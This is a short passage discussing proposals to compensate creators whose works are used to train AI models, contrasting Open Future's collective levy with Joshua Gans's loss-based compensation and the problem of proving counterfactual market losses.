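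Open Future argues that individual licensing mostly serves the largest developers and rights holders and can't cover most of the material used in training. A levy avoids the negotiations and the need to score each output, but collecting societies would still have to decide who deserves how much, and Open Future doesn't specify the size of the main shares. A society could divide the money by streams, sales or membership, which are easier to check than influence but may have little to do with what a work contributed to a model.

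The economist Joshua Gans proposes compensating creators for their losses instead of their contributions. Under the proposal, as Brinsa (2026) describes it in *Involuntary Credit*, developers could train without permission, and creators whose losses exceeded a threshold could later claim their lost profits, which are what they would have earned if the AI had not existed minus what they actually earned. Gans's own books were in a dataset used to train language models, and Gans writes that their inclusion does not show what they contributed or whether a model caused a lost sale.

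Proving a loss also requires a counterfactual, in this case about the market. Brinsa objects that creators would have to pay experts to establish that counterfactual before receiving any money, and Gans concedes that smaller creators may struggle to collect what they are owed.
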